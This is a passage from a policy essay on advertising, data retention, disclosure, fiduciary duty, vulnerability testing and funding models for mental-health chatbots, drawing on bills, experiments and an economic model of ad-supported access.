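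*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law drafted by three advocacy groups, would require much of this separation for all chatbots. Like Utah's law, it bans operators from using chats to choose or tailor ads and from selling chat logs. Fairplay, one of the three groups, says legislators have introduced versions in seven states this year and in the US House, as H.R. 9619.

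The model bill is stricter about emotional states than Utah's law. It would bar operators from inferring a user's emotions or vulnerabilities, or using such inferences, beyond what the user's request requires. A companion app couldn't detect loneliness to time its upgrade offers, but it could still charge for more messages when a user reaches the free limit during an argument, because that requires no inference about mood.

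Read literally, the bill would prevent an operator that shows everyone the same ad from hiding it from someone who describes suicidal plans, because the operator would have to use the chat to decide whether to show the ad. The ban on sales covers chat logs but doesn't clearly cover the email address someone gives when signing up. BetterHelp uploaded such addresses, revealing that their owners had sought therapy, so a separation rule for mental-health chatbots should also cover customer lists and tracking pixels.

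The bill would let operators keep chats for five years. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, so a five-year limit would not yet have deleted any of the conversations it is now selling in bankruptcy. If someone chats once a week, a thief or buyer could obtain about 260 of their conversations under a five-year limit, compared with about four under a 30-day limit.

If a chatbot keeps conversations for only a month, a user who told it about her brother's death will have to explain it again later. An operator could reduce this problem by storing notes on the user's own phone. Deletion also makes it harder to investigate complaints or discover that the chatbot has been giving harmful advice.

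### Telling users about sponsors

Disclosure is cheap and lets operators keep their ad revenue, but it protects people only if they notice it and act on it. Experiments have tested several forms:

| Study | What people saw | Effect on trust | Effect on choices or beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | A "Sponsored" link under answers containing ads | Lower | Less inclined to adopt suggestions |
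| Salvi and colleagues | A warning and "Sponsored" labels on books | Not compared here | 55.5% chose a sponsored book, down from 61.2% |
| *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) | Warnings that the AI tends to flatter and agree | Slightly lower | Little change |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) | An interface that exposed the AI's manipulative tactics | Much lower | Beliefs shifted significantly less |

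The drop in sponsored choices among Salvi and colleagues' readers was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from no effect to about 12 fewer sponsored choices per 100 people. Even when the products were labeled, readers averaged only 35.1% when asked to identify what the chatbot had promoted. The researchers suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with bias in the chatbot's advice.

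The flattery warnings had a similar weakness in an experiment with 2,610 people. They lowered trust a little. About 55% of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw no warning would trust the AI more than a randomly chosen person who saw one. But the warnings did not make people feel less understood or cared for. Feeling understood is a large part of therapy's appeal, and a user who feels understood may keep following the advice despite the warning.

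The manipulation interface did much better. By the same measure, a person without it would trust the AI's intentions more than a person with it about 72% of the time. It probably worked because it pointed out specific tactics, whereas a general label leaves users to work out what the sponsor changed. But it was tested on manipulation rather than on ads in therapy, and an operator that earns money from a sales pitch has little reason to install a tool that exposes the pitch.

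Ad placement also affects how people respond. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 258 conversations, inserted the same ad at four points in each answer, and asked people to compare the versions. When the ad was labeled, people's preference shifted toward placing it at the end. They also tended to like answers less when the ad was easier to notice. Advertisers pay to be noticed, so an operator that wants to please them has a reason to choose positions that users dislike.

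Labels can't help much when a sponsor influences a chatbot's advice without having it name a product. Qiu and Mei point out that payment could change how a chatbot frames a subject as well as which brands it names. A company that sells sleep apps could pay to have a chatbot describe insomnia as a problem that apps solve. Maya would see no brand or label, and the chatbot might never tell her to talk to a doctor. Asking for a neutral comparison removed nearly all the sponsored advice in the flight tests, but it wouldn't help Maya because there would be no products to compare.

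Disclosure can harm users if it makes them trust a chatbot less in general, because they may then dismiss sound advice along with the sales pitch. In the manipulation experiment, trust in AI in general fell in both groups after people learned that the AI had a hidden incentive, whether or not they had used the interface. Removing the sponsor would be safer for someone in crisis than explaining it.

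### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want to regulate the relationship between operator and user instead of listing forbidden techniques. One model is the fiduciary, someone who must put another person's interests ahead of their own, such as a trustee or lawyer. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) applies the legal scholar Jack Balkin's argument that companies entrusted with personal information should owe people duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty.

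The duty of loyalty described in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) would bar the developer of an AI assistant from putting its own interests, or those of a third party such as an advertiser, ahead of the user's. In established professions, this duty bans self-dealing, limits acting under a conflict of interest, and requires professionals to disclose conflicts and remove them where possible.

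A duty of loyalty could reach conduct that narrower rules miss, including biased framing and companion chatbot messages urging users to stay. It would apply whenever a company put its own profit ahead of the user's interests, whether it used a mood score, a system prompt or a message limit to do so. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a list of state bills, includes North Carolina's SB 624, which is based on such a duty.

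The main difficulty is deciding how much a duty of loyalty requires. A strict court might rule that any ad in a therapy chat breaches the duty, while a lenient one might accept any conflict the company discloses, which would protect users little better than a disclosure label. Operators would have to pay for legal advice to deal with this uncertainty, which might be harder for a small developer than for OpenAI. A user would also have to discover the disloyalty before she could sue.

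The American Medical Association's ethics guidance counts a physician as selling a product if the physician is paid to endorse it and the patient orders it elsewhere. A chatbot operator that takes a fee for recommending an app does much the same. The association warns that such sales put undue pressure on patients and erode their trust, but it doesn't ban them. It requires physicians who sell health products to offer only those whose claimed benefits are supported by peer-reviewed research or another unbiased scientific review.

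The AMA's *Sale of Non-Health-Related Goods* (2022) sets stricter rules for goods unrelated to health. A physician may sell them only if, among other conditions, they are inexpensive and the physician takes no share of the profit. If the AMA's rules applied to chatbots, an operator might be able to take money for recommending a well-tested sleep program, but not for recommending bedroom paint.

### Testing with vulnerable users in mind

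An operator can also check before release whether its chatbot gives advice that would harm particular people. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this and tried it on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wrote 48 questions about health and money based on Reddit posts, including one that asked for the best way to deal with feeling isolated and anxious.

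The researchers recruited people with professional experience in health care or finance to invent profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, and kept 72 of them. Each profile covered 14 factors, including income, debt, health and social network. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a chronic illness, little money and nobody to turn to.

Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the answers for safety from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a particular client. The average was about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. For clients with medium vulnerability, it was about a point lower than for a generic user on health questions and nearly the same on financial ones.

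The researchers next added up to five facts about the client to each question, to test whether the chatbots would give better advice if people explained their circumstances. For highly vulnerable clients, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. The facts that professionals considered most relevant helped no more than those that ordinary users said they would mention, probably because the two lists were nearly the same.

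The size of the gap is uncertain. No experts checked the AI judge's ratings, which the researchers describe as a fundamental limitation. The judge's instructions also allowed it to subtract a point for highly vulnerable clients and add one for those with strong resources, so as much as half of the two-point drop could come from the scoring rule. The general conclusion is still plausible, because advice to take a week off work is safer for a person with savings than for one who is behind on rent.

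This kind of testing doesn't block any source of revenue by itself, and it doesn't detect trackers or data sales. It could detect harmful sponsored recommendations, although Kempermann and colleagues didn't include sponsors in their tests. An operator could ask the chatbot the same questions with and without a sponsor's instruction and check whether the advice gets worse for a client with gambling debts. The operator would pay for the tests, and hiring clinicians to check the ratings would be the expensive part.

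The results also suggest that deleting all user data quickly protects privacy but sacrifices some safety, because a chatbot gave somewhat safer advice when it knew more about the person. However, the improvement came from five facts in a single message, which a chatbot can use without storing them for years.

### Who pays if advertisers don't

Every other source of money brings its own conflict with the user. The table describes conflicts of incentive, not documented abuses by chatbot operators:

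| Source of money | Conflict with the user | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | The operator loses revenue when a user recovers and cancels | Easy cancellation and published data on whether users improve |
| Employers | They may want to know which staff are unwell or likely to leave | A ban on giving employers individual data or figures for small teams |
| Insurers | They save money if a chatbot replaces human therapy | A right to see a therapist without trying the chatbot first |
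| Public money | Governments also want to save on care, and police may want records | Multi-year funding and a warrant requirement for chats |

A promise to give employers only totals may not be enough to protect employees' privacy. Suppose an employer receives a report that one person in a team of eight used the chatbot for burnout last month. If one member of the team was off sick that month, her manager can probably guess who it was. The operator could refuse to report on any group smaller than, say, 100 people. Even then, an employee who lost her job would also lose access to the chatbot, possibly when she needed it most.

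Health insurers have a reason to want treatment to work, because untreated depression can lead to expensive care later. But a chatbot costs far less than weekly therapy, so an insurer could save money by offering it to people who need a human therapist. Chat records could also interest companies that sell life or disability insurance, because they often consider an applicant's medical history.

Public funding removes the need to sell anything to the user and can cover people without a job or insurance. But it depends on annual budgets, and a government might use a cheap chatbot to excuse long waits for therapists. To address the risk of surveillance, the model chatbot bill requires officials to get a wiretap warrant before demanding chats.

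A subscription involves the fewest outsiders, but it excludes people who can't pay, and they are central to the best argument for ads.

### Whether ads give poorer people access

People who can't afford care rely on chatbots more than others do. In a survey of 1,343 US adults, KFF (2026), a health-policy research organization, found that 30% of uninsured people had used AI for mental-health advice in the past year, compared with 14% of insured people. Among people with household incomes under $40,000 who had used AI for health questions, 32% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason. If ads pay for the chatbots that people without affordable care use, a ban on ads could leave them with a worse service or none, while people who can afford therapy could still get it.

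*Monetizing Intelligence* models this argument mathematically. In its model, a single company chooses the quality, price and number of ads for each plan, and people differ in how much they value quality. If the company can sell only subscriptions, it provides nothing useful to the half of people who value quality least. A cheap plan for them would tempt richer customers to switch, and the company would lose more from the switching than it earned from the plan.

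Ads change this calculation because the company also earns money from the people it serves. The lowest level of demand that still gets useful service is:

½ − λ ÷ (2 × (1 − δ))

Demand runs from 0 for the person who values quality least to 1 for the person who values it most. The number λ measures how much more the company earns from ads when its service improves, and δ is the share of the service's usefulness that the heaviest ad load destroys. With λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.6, one of the paper's examples, the cutoff falls from ½ to ¼. Using the paper's other formulas, everyone's outcome in that example can be worked out:

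| People, from lowest to highest demand | What they get when the company can use ads | Compared with subscriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | Nothing useful | No change |
| Next 42% | Useful service with the most ads | Better off |
| Next 18% | Service with fewer ads | Worse off |
| Last 15% | The same ad-free service at a higher price | Worse off |

People who pay to avoid ads are worse off because the cheaper plans have become less attractive. They have less reason to downgrade, so the company can charge them more for the same service.

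A limit on ads can be better for users than either a ban or no limit. In another of the paper's examples, users' total benefit was highest when the company could use up to about 78% of the maximum ad load. It was about 18% higher than under a ban and 55% higher than with no limit, but this result depends on the numbers chosen. When some people still get nothing useful, even a slight limit on ads reduces users' total benefit because it leaves more people without service.

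The model supports the claim that ads can widen access, but it leaves out most of what makes ads in therapy worrying. In the model, ads do harm only by making the service less useful. A person who gets a free chatbot and then takes out a ruinous loan through an ad would count as having gained. The model also measures willingness to pay, so a poor person with severe depression can appear not to value help.

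Current prices weaken the access argument further. ChatGPT earns about $1 billion a year from ads and has about 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay, which is about 90 cents a year per user. The ads run in only a few countries, so the revenue per person who sees them is higher. If, hypothetically, 100 million people saw them, it would be $10 a year. The Go plan costs $96 a year and still has ads, while the $20-a-month plan, which has no ads, costs $240.

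The amount another funder would have to replace is therefore small so far, although it could rise quickly as the ad business grows. Free access is also possible without ads. OpenAI lets people on the free plan refuse ads in return for fewer messages, and Claude has a free plan without ads. Ads seem to allow a more generous free plan, which has some value for a person who would otherwise run out of messages on a bad night.

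It isn't clear how many of the people who need this help are on free plans. KFF reported who used AI for mental-health advice, but not whether they paid for it. The study of simulated ChatGPT accounts suggested that poorer users may also see more ads. Advertisers expect to earn back what they spend, so users who are poor and in distress may still pay for a free chatbot by buying the advertised products.

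### A free chatbot without ads

The safeguards work better together. Suppose a nonprofit runs a free mental-health chatbot for 100,000 people a year at a hypothetical cost of $12 each, or $1.2 million. A public health agency pays $800,000 under a five-year contract, and a group of employers and insurers pays the other $400,000 into a common fund. Their fees are fixed, so the nonprofit earns nothing extra when people chat longer, and the funders receive only the total number of users.

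The chatbot carries no ads and accepts no payment for recommendations. It can name only products that clinicians have put on a public list, using the medical profession's rule that independent research must support the claimed benefits. The nonprofit uses no outside trackers and never uploads its users' addresses. It deletes conversations after 30 days, and users can keep notes on their own phones. Its terms include a duty of loyalty that users can enforce in court and require the nonprofit to delete all remaining chats if it closes.

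Before each release, the nonprofit tests the chatbot with profiles of vulnerable people. Using six questions and nine profiles, as Kempermann and colleagues did for each subject, gives 54 combinations. Running each combination ten times produces 540 answers, few enough for clinicians to read them all.

When Maya writes that she wakes at four every morning feeling hopeless, the chatbot asks whether she is safe and how long this has been going on. It describes cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia, suggests she see a doctor about her mood, and tells her where she can get free help. Her employer may help fund the chatbot, but it doesn't learn that she wrote.

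Even with these safeguards, a thief could steal up to a month of conversations. The underlying model might give bad advice that the tests missed, and the nonprofit would be slower to notice because old chats are deleted. The clinicians who write the product list could have commercial ties, which they would have to declare. The public agency might also offer the chatbot as a response to requests for more therapists.

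The nonprofit's biggest weakness is its funding. If the employers and insurers withdrew, it would lose a third of its budget, enough to serve about 33,000 people. It would have to turn people away or limit everyone's messages, and some would probably go to an assistant with ads.
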